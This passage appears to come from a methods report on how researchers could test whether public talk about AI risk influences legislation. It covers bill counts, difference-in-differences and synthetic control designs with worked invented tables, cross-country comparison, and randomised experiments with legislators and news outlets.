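Federal laws are the clearest example of a sample too small for this comparison. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) scanned 82,967 bills from the six Congresses since 2015 for *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*. They found 558 with titles that matched AI terms, of which 14 became law. Even if ten of those 14 had followed quiet news weeks and four had followed busy ones, that would be weak evidence of an effect, because 14 coin tosses give a split at least that uneven about 18 percent of the time.

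| Outcome | Approximate number | Frequent enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal AI laws | 14 in six Congresses | No |
| Federal AI bills introduced | 558 in six Congresses | Only for large effects |
| State AI laws | 144 in 2025 | Only after many years |
| State AI bills introduced | 1,208 in 2025 | Possibly |
| AI posts by members of Congress | 1,477 from 2017 to 2019 | Yes |

The state figures come from *2025 State of State AI Policy*, and the post count comes from Schiff's study of Congress. Consumer Federation of America (2025) counted 219 state AI laws for the same year, but even at that rate, it would take about five years to reach 1,000. Only a minority of these laws regulate AI companies directly, so a researcher studying strict regulation would have far fewer cases. Remarks in legislatures are another frequent outcome, and Stanford HAI found that mentions of AI in legislative proceedings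 keep rising worldwide.

State bills provide less information than the same number of independent cases would. Most legislatures finish their sessions by July, as Tech Policy Press noted, so hundreds of bills appear in the same few months, and national news pressure is the same in every state on a given day. If ten warnings or bills share each day's news and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, the researcher needs 1.9 times as many cases, or about 5,100 per group.

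These numbers apply only to detecting that busy news changes policy. Estimating the effect of coverage is harder still, because it means dividing the effect of busy news on policy by its effect on coverage. If the 1,200 incidents in the AI Incident Database were otherwise as informative as the 5,212 disasters, the standard error would rise from 25 points to about 53. The 95 percent confidence interval would then extend more than 100 points in each direction, too wide to be useful. Researchers also usually want the F-statistic, which measures the strength of an instrument, to be at least 10. It was about 11 in the disaster study and would fall to about 3 with the AI incidents.

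For now, a competing-news study could probably test whether coverage of an AI warning makes legislators speak about it, but not whether coverage makes Congress pass laws.

### Other shocks to attention

Other events also cause sudden changes in attention to AI risk, called *attention shocks*. Most are too rare for the kind of comparison described above, and each has its own flaws.

Unplanned resignations surprise the public, but the person resigning picks the day and may be reacting to events that officials also know about. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, one day before the company disclosed another incident with its models. Even if a resignation's timing were unrelated to other events, it would still be a single case. Resignations would be more useful in the competing-news design, if there were enough of them with similar warnings and different amounts of other news.

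A leak is better in one respect, because neither the company nor the government chooses its date. However, the leaker may choose a date just before a vote, and a newspaper may hold the story until it can confirm the details. A leak also gives officials new facts. If they act after safety test results leak, they may be responding mainly to the results rather than to the amount of public discussion.

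Film studios set release dates months ahead, so a film's opening is unlikely to be a response to that week's AI news. The best-known example is *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI. President Joe Biden watched it at Camp David with his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, before signing his executive order on AI in October 2023. Reed told reporters that Biden "saw plenty more to worry about", according to Fortune (2023). But The Independent reported that Biden had been in meetings about AI for months before the order, and had discussed it twice with his science advisers and raised it at two cabinet meetings. He would very likely have issued the order without seeing the film, and nobody can tell from one viewing whether the film changed any of its clauses.

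Documentaries about AI risk can be part of a campaign. *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened on 27 March 2026. *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* (Tallerico, 2026) had already given that date when the film premiered at the festival. According to Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehods And False Balance*, the film ends with a call to action by Tristan Harris and a code that directs viewers to a website. Harris's organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute for work that included AI policy. If such groups also lobby when a film comes out, the release date can't separate the film's effect from the effect of their lobbying. Bad weather on the opening weekend would be a better instrument, since it might keep people in some cities from seeing the film without affecting the lobbying.

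News outages, such as a newspaper strike or a technical failure at a social media platform, reduce talk for reasons that usually have nothing to do with AI. But a platform failure typically lasts hours, too short to change most policy, and legislators can get the same news elsewhere. A long strike reduces coverage of everything, including how legislators vote, so it has the same problem with donors as a natural disaster. The closure of a local newspaper lasts longer but is better suited to comparing places than days. Researchers who can persuade news outlets to publish stories at random times don't need to wait for an outage.

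## Comparing states and countries

If AI risk talk changes policy, policy should change more in places that get more of the talk. The American states are convenient for testing this because they share a federal government and their legislatures introduce enough AI bills to compare. *Difference-in-differences* compares the change over time in places more exposed to the talk with the change in less exposed places. *Synthetic control* uses a weighted average of other places as a stand-in for one exposed place.

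### Subtracting one change from another

A difference-in-differences study has six steps:

1. Choose the exposed places and date the exposure.
2. Choose comparison places that were not exposed, or less so.
3. Choose one outcome and count it the same way everywhere.
4. Collect that outcome for several periods before the exposure (the *pre-period*).
5. Subtract the change in the comparison places from the change in the exposed places.
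6. Run placebo tests, which look for an effect where none should exist, and report the uncertainty.

Suppose newspapers in ten states run a long series on the dangers of AI, and newspapers in ten other states don't. The table uses invented figures for the average number of bills per state that would restrict AI companies.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3, after the series | Change from session 2 to 3 |
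|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed states | 3 | 6 | 15 | +9 |
| Comparison states | 2 | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| Difference | 1 | 2 | 5 | +3 |

The estimated effect of the series is three bills per state. The estimate would have been nine using only the exposed states, and five using only session 3.

The estimate depends on *parallel trends*, the assumption that average outcomes in the two groups would have followed parallel paths without the exposure (Callaway and Sant'Anna, *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, 2018). Nobody can check this for session 3, but the earlier sessions give weak evidence. Between sessions 1 and 2, the exposed states gained three bills and the comparison states gained two. A placebo test that dated the series one session earlier would therefore find an "effect" of one bill.

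In percentage terms, the series had no effect. Bills doubled in both groups between sessions 1 and 2, then grew by 150 percent in both, so the trends were parallel throughout. The exposed states gained three more bills only because they started from a higher number. State AI bills nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, so the choice between counts and percentages could decide the result in real data too. The researcher should base that choice on pre-period data, before looking at later outcomes.

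Another placebo test uses an outcome that the series could not have affected, such as bills on road repair. If those also rose faster in the exposed states, the legislatures there were probably just busier.

The margin of error should reflect the number of states, not the number of bills, because bills in the same legislature are not independent and one year resembles the next. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and colleagues assigned imaginary laws to randomly chosen states and found that the usual calculation produced "significant" effects up to 45 percent of the time, when the rate should have been 5 percent. A simple safeguard is to label a random ten of the 20 states "exposed", repeat this thousands of times, and count how often the gap is at least as large as the real one.

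### Building a synthetic state

When only one state is exposed, there may be no other state similar enough to compare it with. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller had this problem when they studied California's 1988 tobacco control programme in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (2010). They built a synthetic California from other states and estimated that by 2000 the programme had cut annual cigarette sales by about 26 packs per person.

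The researcher picks a weight of zero or more for each possible comparison state, with the weights adding up to one, so that the weighted average of those states matches the exposed state as closely as possible in the pre-period. In this invented example, the best weights are 0.75 for state A, 0.25 for state B and zero for state C.

| AI bills | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4, after exposure |
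|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed state | 5 | 7 | 11 | 20 |
| State A | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| State B | 8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| State C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Synthetic state (0.75 × A + 0.25 × B) | 5 | 7 | 11 | 17 |

The synthetic state matches the exposed one exactly for three years, but in year 4 the exposed state has three more bills. A real study would use more years and also match traits such as income and party control. Because the weights don't depend on year 4, the researcher can fix and publish them before seeing the result.

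Synthetic control compares a state with a weighted average of other states, which can never be higher than the highest of them. This is a problem for the states people most want to study. According to Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* (2025), New York had introduced more AI measures that year than any other state, so no weighted average of other states could match its count. Abadie and colleagues advise against the method when the fit is poor. *Synthetic Difference-in-Differences (SDID) in Stata* describes a hybrid that offers one way around this, since the comparison has to move in parallel with the exposed state but need not be at the same level.

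The researcher can also drop each weighted state in turn, or rerun the analysis as if the exposure had come earlier. The Urban Institute's *The Synthetic Control Method as a Tool to Understand State Policy* (2017) covers both checks. If the three extra bills disappear when the researcher drops state B, the finding may reflect something unusual about state B.

*Placebo inference* measures the uncertainty. The researcher builds a synthetic version of each comparison state, as if it had been the exposed one, and ranks the exposed state's gap among these placebo gaps. The p-value is the share of all states, including the exposed one, with a gap at least as large as the exposed state's. In the tobacco data, California ranked first of 39 states, so *The Synthetic Control Method in Stata* (Mendez, 2026) gives a p-value of 1/39, or 0.026.

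With one exposed state and 49 comparison states, the p-value cannot fall below 1 in 50, or 0.02, however large the effect. Removing comparison states raises this minimum. The tobacco study left out states with large programmes of their own, as *Synthetic Control in Stata* notes, and an AI study would have to leave out states with similar campaigns. If that removed 31 of the 49, the lowest possible p-value would be 1 in 19, or about 0.053, and no result could be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

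### What still varies when everyone hears the same warnings

Both methods need places that differ in exposure, but AI risk talk reaches every state at once. Suppose the extinction statement led every state to introduce five extra bills, and heavier local coverage led some states to introduce a sixth. Difference-in-differences would give an estimate of one bill, because subtracting one group of states from the other removes the five they share. Comparing states can therefore show whether *extra* exposure matters, but it can't measure the effect of talk that reached every state equally.

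Local newspapers are the best-studied source of extra exposure. Snyder and Strömberg (2008), in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, used the fact that newspaper markets and US congressional districts rarely line up. A paper writes more about a member of Congress if more of its readers live in that member's district. In north-western Missouri, 93 percent of the readers of the *St. Joseph News-Press* lived in one district, but only 18 percent of the *Kansas City Star*'s did, although people in the southern part of the district read the *Star*. To measure the match between papers and a district, they added this up over all the papers sold there:

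> match = sum of (paper's share of newspaper sales in the district × share of the paper's readers who live in the district)

For example, if one newspaper has 70 percent of sales in a district and 90 percent of its readers live there, and another has 30 percent of sales and 10 percent of its readers there, the match is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The table shows the differences they found between a perfect match and no match.

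| Outcome | Difference with a perfect match |
|---|---|
| Articles about the member in a typical paper | About 50 more a year |
| Voters who can name a House candidate | 28 percentage points more |
| Member's appearances as a witness at hearings | 46 percent more, or about 1.5 per two-year Congress |
| Gap between the parties' voting records | 25 percent smaller |
| Federal spending per person | About 10 percent more |

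Well-matched places might differ in other ways, so Snyder and Strömberg also used redistricting. When new district lines took effect in 1992, the match improved in 1,376 counties and worsened in 1,532, for reasons that had little to do with residents' interest in politics. This is a difference-in-differences design in which exposure rises in some places and falls in others. The effect on voters' knowledge held up well, but the effect on spending shrank to between 3 and 5 percent and was only marginally significant. They attributed the weaker spending result to how slowly federal budgets change. As a placebo test, they also looked at knowledge of senators, whose coverage shouldn't depend on House districts, and found that people in well-matched areas didn't know more about them.

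*Press Coverage and Accountability in State Legislatures* (Myers 2025) applied the design to the states from 2000 to 2022. Legislators sponsored about two more bills, 7 percent above the median, for each standard deviation increase in the match. The difference fell to 5 percent when the paper compared only legislators of the same party in the same chamber and year. So local coverage seems to make legislators more active.

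An AI version would face two difficulties. First, AI bills are rare. MultiState.ai counted 1,208 in 2025, or about 0.16 for each of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators, so a 7 percent increase would be roughly 0.01 bills per legislator. Second, a good match brings more coverage of the *legislator*, not of AI. If AI bills rose faster in well-matched districts after 2022, that would suggest legislators respond more to a national subject when local reporters cover them. But they could have been responding to ChatGPT itself rather than to warnings about it. A cleaner source of variation would be a newspaper chain that runs the same investigation of AI harms in all its papers, regardless of what is happening in each legislature.

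Other local differences have their own weaknesses.

A warning about AI risk published in English may reach French-speaking Quebec or Geneva later than Toronto or London, so comparing policy in these places could help isolate the warning's effect. But Quebec also has its own legal tradition and party system, which could explain a difference in policy, and the delay may be short now that software translates a news story in seconds.

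An advocacy group may campaign in only five states. It will usually pick states where it expects to win, so the bills it supports might have passed there anyway. Researchers would get a much better comparison if the group chose its five states at random from a list of ten.

Researchers can use legislative calendars to compare legislatures that were still accepting bills when the pause letter appeared with those that were not. Texas, for example, holds a regular session only in odd-numbered years, and its 2023 deadline for filing most bills was 10 March, 12 days before the letter. Such dates follow rules far older than AI risk talk, so the talk did not influence them. However, OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and almost any legislature that could respond to the letter could also respond to the model, which makes the two effects hard to separate. A legislature that had stopped accepting bills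 can also act in its next session, so the comparison measures delay more than lasting effects.

The number of AI companies in a state is a poor measure of its exposure to AI risk talk. Local reporters probably write more about AI where these companies have offices, but the companies also lobby, pay taxes and employ voters. In *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) speculated that technology firms slow down bills in rich Democratic states. They also found fewer failed bills in states with strong business ecosystems, and suggested that businesses help improve the drafting. Industry presence could therefore push the estimate in either direction, and a researcher could not tell whether it reflected talk, lobbying or expertise. Controlling for disclosed lobbying would help little because state lobbying records are so uneven.

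### The traits that exposed and comparison states must share

A fair comparison needs states that were about equally likely to act on AI before the exposure. Three studies give some idea of what predicts action. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) followed 181 bills from 2018 to 2022, of which states enacted 27. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 more recent bills and looked for combinations of state traits associated with high or low activity. *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* (Eunji Emily Kim, 2025) analysed more than 600 bills from 2017 to 2025.

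| Trait | States that introduce bills or adopt laws | Support for a bill and its passage |
|---|---|---|
| Party | Democratic-leaning states introduce more; full Democratic control is weakly linked with adoption | Bills pass more often when the sponsor is aligned with both the legislature and the governor |
| Ideology | No clear link with the legislature's average ideology | Conservative legislators are less likely to support consumer protection bills |
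| Wealth and size | Richer states introduce more, and larger economies adopt more | Bills fail more often in richer states and in those with larger economies |
| Age | States with younger populations introduce more | Not tested |
| Capacity | Mixed results for professional legislatures, which have more staff and longer sessions | Institutional capacity is linked with passage |

Large states appear more likely to pass at least one AI bill because they introduce so many, even though each bill appears less likely to pass. In the first half of 2025, New York introduced the most AI measures but Texas passed the most, by Brookings' count. Researchers therefore need to balance states on different traits when studying introductions than when studying enactments.

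Results differ on whether a state's capacity affects its adoption of AI laws. *Regulating AI in State Governments* (2026) found that professional institutions and economic capacity drove adoption, while Parinandi and colleagues found no significant link with legislative professionalism. With 27 laws to explain, they could easily have missed a real link. They also found that states adopted fewer AI laws when inflation was high. But they used the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year, so the result could reflect anything else that happened in those few years.

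A trait that never changes can still bias difference-in-differences if its influence changes. Parinandi and colleagues found that partisanship in voting grew faster on AI bills than on other subjects. They estimated that Republicans had an 84 percent chance of voting for a consumer protection bill on AI, compared with 99.8 percent for Democrats. If most of the exposed states are Democratic, a widening gap between the parties will look like an effect of the talk. Comparing Democratic states only with other Democratic states would remove much of this problem. Researchers could also balance the groups of states on attitudes if they had measured them beforehand, as *How New Issues Become Polarized* did in its survey of state legislators.

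The researcher should match on traits as they were before the exposure. *Regulating AI* (2026) counts 31 states with committees that study AI and cites a finding that such states were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. Matching on committees could be a mistake, because risk talk may have led a state to found one, which would make the committee a mediator.

### When the comparison states are affected too

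Both methods assume that exposing one state does not affect the others. This assumption fails if legislators copy bills from other states. Suppose a local campaign leads to four extra bills in the exposed state, and each comparison state copies one of them. The estimated effect would then be three bills instead of four. If each comparison state copied all four, the estimate would be zero, even though the campaign had led to four extra bills in every state in the comparison.

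The evidence on copying between states is mixed. Kim found only limited reuse of text between states across sessions, and much of the similarity came from legislators reintroducing their own state's bills. Parinandi and colleagues found that states were no more likely to adopt an AI law after a neighbour had. But *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), which looks closely at North Carolina, found states reusing each other's governance tools, such as inventories.

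Speaking on the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), Srinivas Parinandi gave reasons not to rely on his own result. The data end in 2022, and the usual test checks whether a neighbouring state passed a law the year before, so it can mistake independent action for copying. He thought consumer groups had driven many of the protective laws and big technology companies had driven the laws meant to attract investment. Both work across the country, so they can connect states that are not neighbours.

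California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which place much the same requirements on large AI developers, are not independent cases. The advocacy group Encode AI co-sponsored SB 53 and campaigned for the RAISE Act. New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, and California's governor signed SB 53 in September. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December with amendments that drew heavily on SB 53, so the two laws share advocates and some of their wording and drafters. Using California as a comparison for New York would therefore subtract part of the effect being measured, while a study that treated the laws as two separate successes for local risk talk would count some of the same work twice.

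Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing the text of bills and tracking which groups support them, then leaving out comparison states closely linked to the exposed state. The remaining states are more independent of it, but there are fewer of them and they are probably less similar to it.

Federal action can affect every state at once. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. According to Denford and colleagues, the order directs the attorney general to challenge laws that hold back American leadership in AI and lets the government withhold infrastructure funds from states that don't comply.

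Tech Policy Press counted 109 state AI laws enacted by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 by the same date a year earlier. Comparing states can't show whether the order caused the drop, because it applied to all 50. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota also had no regular session in 2026, which alone could explain a drop of 12 laws.

The order could still distort a study of risk talk, because it didn't threaten all states equally. The Institute for Family Studies reports that the administration singled out the RAISE Act and Colorado's AI law as examples of the state laws it wanted to override. If the states with the most risk talk also had the strictest laws, the order probably held them back more than the others, which would hide some of the talk's effect. Ending the study on 10 December 2025 would avoid this problem but leave out the busiest year of talk so far.

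### States exposed at different times

Local campaigns and scandals reach the exposed states in different years. The laws they might lead to are also spread over several years. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) count 26 states that enacted rules between 2019 and 2025 on deceptive AI content in elections.

Researchers long handled such cases with a regression that gives each state and each year its own baseline. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains that this works well when there are only two periods. But Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that when states are exposed at different times, the regression averages many small comparisons, some of which use already exposed states as the comparison group. Those comparisons bias the estimate if the effect grows over time, as in this invented example. Without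 a campaign, every state would introduce five AI bills a year.

| AI bills | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A, campaign in 2024 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| State B, campaign in 2025 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| State C, no campaign | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The campaign in state B added one bill in 2025. Comparing its change with state A's gives (6 − 5) − (9 − 6) = −2, which wrongly suggests that the campaign prevented two bills. The error arises because state A's bills were still rising from its own campaign, and the subtraction assumes that state B would have had the same rise without a campaign.

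Callaway and Sant'Anna solve this by estimating a separate effect for each group of states in each year, using only comparison states that are not yet exposed or never will be, and then averaging the results. Here that correctly gives an effect of one bill for state A in 2024, four for state A in 2025, and one for state B in 2025. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) points out that the approach assumes no anticipation. If legislators in state B had heard that the campaign was coming and drafted bills in 2024, the state's starting point would be too high.

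The solution also requires some unexposed states. Without state C, there would be no comparison state in 2025. National AI risk talk exposes every state, so no estimator can make this comparison.

### The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States

Commentators often compare whole countries instead. The policy record for 2023 looks promising for such a comparison because three powers took different routes. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that the EU advanced its AI Act, the UK published a white paper and hosted the AI Safety Summit, and President Biden issued an executive order while Congress passed no comprehensive law.

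These facts support opposite conclusions. Rishi Sunak quoted the extinction statement, and the UK relied largely on voluntary arrangements. The EU started with present harms and passed a binding law. This difference fits the theory that talk of extinction weakens regulation. But all three governments did more about AI in the year that warnings multiplied, which fits the theory that such talk strengthens it.

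The three cases differ in too many other ways. Suppose a researcher ranks them by how strict their rules are and then looks for a factor that ranks them the same way. An unrelated factor will match that ranking by chance one time in six, because there are six ways to order three cases. With ten unrelated factors, such as the size of the AI industry, the number of parties in government and trust in the press, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84 percent. Placebo inference doesn't help either, because the lowest p-value it can produce with three cases is 0.33.

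The three also influenced each other. Ursula von der Leyen and the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, attended the British summit in November 2023, and Biden signed his order two days before it opened. If British alarm changed American policy, researchers can't use the United States to estimate what would have happened without that alarm.

Measuring AI risk talk is also hard. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* compares coverage in six countries, but it samples only English-language articles and includes no EU member. Adding the EU's 27 members would provide more languages and newspapers but not 27 separate outcomes, because EU laws such as the AI Act and the ban on nudification apps apply to all of them. Treating the United States as one case would count too few outcomes, because a comparison of national laws omits state bills. State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023,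 440 percent more than the year before.

A few cases can still refute a sweeping claim. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the pause letter and the extinction statement, so a government did not need those warnings to propose a binding AI law. But comparing the Act with British and American policy can't show whether the warnings changed the Act's clauses.

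## Experiments on legislators, their staff and the news

In any comparison between states, the exposed states may have differed in some way nobody measured. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which legislators receive a message, or in which week a newspaper publishes a story.

### What random assignment fixes

Suppose a think tank sends a report on the dangers of AI to 500 state legislators, chosen at random from 1,000. On average, the two groups should be alike in party, donors, private calls from lobbyists and unannounced plans for bills. If the legislators who got the report later sponsor more AI bills than the others, either the report caused the difference or it arose by chance, and the researcher can calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. The researcher doesn't need to control for lobbying, and reverse causation isn't a problem because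 the legislators' plans didn't affect who received the report.

The experiment still measures only the effect of extra exposure, as comparisons between states do, because both groups hear the national discussion. Lobbyists are unlikely to notice 500 copies of a report, so the estimate also leaves out any opposition that a national campaign would provoke. The result strictly applies only to the legislators, message and year in the experiment.

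### Emails about AI to 7,300 legislative offices

For *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank on AI policy to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. They assigned each office at random to one of three kinds of email:

- *Narrative*: a story about AI, such as the growing competition between the United States and China, or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition software
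- *Expert information*: neutral facts about AI, with a fact sheet
- *Background*: basic information about the think tank and a link to its website, which served as the control

Each kind of email came in two versions, one emphasising technological competition and the other ethical implications, for six emails in all. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar in December 2021. Schiff and Schiff measured whether an office clicked through to further material, registered for the webinar or attended it.

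Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control, and narratives raised it by 34 percent. Schiff and Schiff concluded that stories work as well as expert information, even on a technical subject. The ethical and economic versions also worked as well as each other, whatever the legislator's party. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states with less experience of AI policy.

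This is good evidence that a story about AI gets legislative offices to click. Part of the increase may be due to the links themselves, since a story about a wrongful arrest is more tempting than a think tank's home page. Every office received an email, so the experiment compares ways of writing to legislators and can't show what would have happened without contact. It took place about a year before ChatGPT came out, and none of the emails warned of extinction or loss of control.

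Other email trials suggest that the best message depends on the recipient. *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails—but only Democrats* (2022) describes a trial of emails to 6,509 state legislators about childhood trauma and behavioural health. Figures on the cost to the legislator's own state made only Democrats more likely to open the email. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* reports five trials on substance use, each with 5,946 to 11,212 emails. The emails went only to policymakers the team had already identified as champions of the subject, so the trials provide little evidence about how to interest anyone else.

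### Why clicks can't be converted into laws

Schiff and Schiff's result is a 34 percent increase in clicks on emails, not in the chance that AI laws pass. Suppose, as an invented example, that 3,650 offices get a narrative email and 5 percent of them would have clicked on a background email. A 34 percent increase takes the rate to 6.7 percent, so about 62 more offices click.

The number of laws that result depends on what those 62 offices do next, which the experiment did not measure.

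| | Low guess | Middle guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra clickers who cosponsor an AI bill because of what they read | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Rise in a bill's chance of passing for each extra cosponsor | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | 2 points |
| Expected number of extra laws | 0.0006 | 0.03 | 0.6 |

The highest answer is 1,000 times the lowest, and all three are consistent with the same 34 percent. Measuring clicks more precisely would not narrow the range. Even the direction is uncertain, because an aide to a legislator who opposes regulation may click to prepare arguments against it.

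Comparing the offices that clicked with those that didn't would not isolate the email's effect. The researchers randomised the emails, but the offices chose whether to click, and an office that already planned an AI bill had more reason to click. Such offices would sponsor more AI bills even if the email had no effect.

The valid comparison is between everyone sent a narrative and everyone sent the background email. Bill sponsorship is public, but there were too few AI bills at the time to measure an effect on it reliably. According to *How New Issues Become Polarized*, state legislatures introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, or fewer than 40 a year. Three equal groups of offices would each account for about 12 bills a year. A 34 percent increase would raise one group's total to about 17, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

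### Experiments that measured positions on bills

Some experiments outside AI have measured whether legislators cosponsor a bill, support it in public or vote for it. For *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Zelizer worked with a staffer for the Veterans Caucus of a state legislature. The staffer gave 76 members one-to-one briefings on four bills each, chosen at random from 16 bills to help veterans. Zelizer could then compare each member's response to the four briefed bills with their response to the other 12, using 1,216 legislator-bill pairs in total.

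Members cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1 percent of the others. The briefings added about 16 signatures. After adjusting for differences between bills and between legislators, Zelizer estimated the effect at 5.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7.

The effect was about the same whether or not a bill reached the floor. Members would have heard of the bills that did anyway, so the briefings seem to have done more than make members aware that a bill existed. They mainly influenced members who had often supported the sponsor's other bills, and had little effect on the rest. If warnings about AI work the same way, they could widen the gap between supporters and opponents of regulation.

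Members briefed on one bill that contained a serious drafting error were 17 points less likely to vote for it, so the briefings did not simply create goodwill. Zelizer cautions that this is a single bill, which he chose after seeing what happened to it.

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments conducted with lobbyists between 2016 and 2018. In the first, in the legislature that Zelizer had already studied, a disabled veteran who campaigned for veterans' causes briefed some members, and the caucus staffer gave others the same information. In the other three, in a north-eastern state, lobbyists for colleges sent legislators material on education funding and asked them to tweet their support.

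Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in the summer of 2008, then gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted.

The table gives adjusted effects where the researchers reported them, with standard errors in brackets.

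| Experiment | Sample | Treatment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelizer | 76 legislators, 16 bills | Briefing by a caucus staffer | Cosponsorship up 5.0 points (1.7) |
| Camp and colleagues, 1 | 81 legislators, 16 bills | Briefing by a veterans' advocate | Cosponsorship down 1.2 points (2.1) |
| Camp and colleagues, 1 | Same legislators and bills | Same briefing by a caucus staffer | Cosponsorship up 4.0 points (3.1) |
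| Camp and colleagues, 2 | 210 legislators, 2 budget items | Emailed research report | Supportive tweets down 1.4 points (1.4) |
| Camp and colleagues, 3 | 206 legislators, same 2 items | Report by email and post | Supportive tweets down 0.9 points (1.7) |
| Camp and colleagues, 4 | 196 legislators, 1 programme | Email from a trade association's president | No tweets in either group |
| Butler and Nickerson | New Mexico's legislature | Poll results for the legislator's district | Votes closer to constituents' views |

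The staffer's second set of briefings shows how chance can distort even a randomised experiment. Legislators cosponsored 26.7 percent of the bills on which the staffer briefed them and 16.3 percent of the bills in the control group. But two popular bills had, by chance, ended up in the briefed group too often. Adjusting for this cut the estimated effect from more than 10 percentage points to 4.

### Why these experiments disagree

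Camp and colleagues concluded that legislators trust a nonpartisan staffer more than a lobbyist. This is plausible, since both gave the same information face to face. But the adjusted gap between them is 5.2 points, with a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way, so it could be due to chance. The staffer's effect that year was not statistically significant. Better support comes from comparing the lobbyist's effect, which was probably no larger than about 3 points, with the 5 points Zelizer found for the staffer a year earlier. That comparison isn't randomized, though, and the bills and some of the circumstances had changed between the two years.

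The three email experiments provide much less information than their sample sizes suggest, because hardly anyone tweeted. In the second experiment, the group that didn't receive the research report posted six supportive tweets, and the group that did posted three. Both groups had received the request to tweet, so the experiment tested only whether the report added anything. In the fourth, nobody tweeted, but zero out of 96 is still compatible with a true rate of about 3 percent.

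Timing may also matter, because the contents of the bills were largely settled by the time the lobbyists made contact. Camp and colleagues note that lobbying could have more influence on which bills a legislature considers, or on how it drafts them. During the fourth experiment, dozens of colleges were also meeting legislators about the same programme, so one more email may have added little. Similarly, one more warning might have little effect on a legislator who heard about AI every day in the autumn of 2026.

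In the New Mexico experiment, legislators learned from a poll what their own voters wanted, which bears directly on their chances of re-election, while the other experiments gave legislators facts about policy. This supports the idea that AI risk talk could influence policy through public opinion, if the talk changes voters' minds and legislators find out.

The effects also depend on the setting and on who makes contact. Camp and colleagues describe an experiment in which lobbying legislators' staff changed the legislators' positions only if the lobbyist took the staffer out to dinner. In another, calls from an interest group's staff had no effect on legislators, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents had one. Donating money can also help people get meetings. When a political organisation tried to arrange meetings with 191 congressional offices, it randomly chose whether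 to reveal that the attendees were campaign donors. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when it did.

Briefings, constituents, party leaders and news stories can't all have large, reliable effects on legislators' positions, because those positions would then swing constantly. Camp and colleagues suggest that legislators must ignore most appeals most of the time. It would therefore take more than one experiment to show that a single AI briefing has a large effect.

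### News stories published on random dates

AI risk talk reaches legislators mostly through the media, and researchers can randomise media coverage too. King, Schneer and White spent three years persuading American news outlets to take part in an experiment for *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017). According to the abstract, they recruited 48 outlets, most of them small. Participants included *The Nation* and *High Country News*.

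Each experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers chose a policy area, such as immigration, and two consecutive weeks in which they expected no major news about it.
2. Between two and five outlets agreed on a subject within that area, and each prepared an article.
3. A coin toss decided in which of the two weeks the outlets would publish.
4. The researchers compared Twitter posts about the policy area in the two weeks.

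The 35 experiments ran between October 2014 and March 2016 and covered 11 policy areas. The outlets published about three more articles on the policy area in the chosen weeks than in the others. The extra articles led to 13,166 additional posts over six days and moved the balance of opinion in the posts about 2.3 percentage points towards the view in the articles. Different people may have chosen to post, so the shift doesn't show how many people changed their minds.

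King and colleagues report a 62.7 percent increase in discussion, but this compares the extra posts from the whole period with a single day's normal volume. Spread over six days, the increase is about 10 percent a day. Its size is also uncertain. The researchers kept adding experiments until the result was statistically significant, and they say a rough confidence interval would run from about zero to twice the estimate.

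The experiment shows that a few small outlets can make the public talk more about a subject. It did not measure any policy outcome, so it provides evidence for only one link in the chain from news to law. Adding legislators' posts as an outcome would be easy, but there might be too few posts to detect an effect. In the data on Congress from 2017 to 2019, members together sent fewer than seven tweets about AI a week. At seven a week, 35 control weeks would contain 245 tweets, and a 10 percent increase would bring the 35 treated weeks to about 270. Chance alone would often produce a gap of 25. Members probably post about AI more often now, which would make an effect easier to detect.

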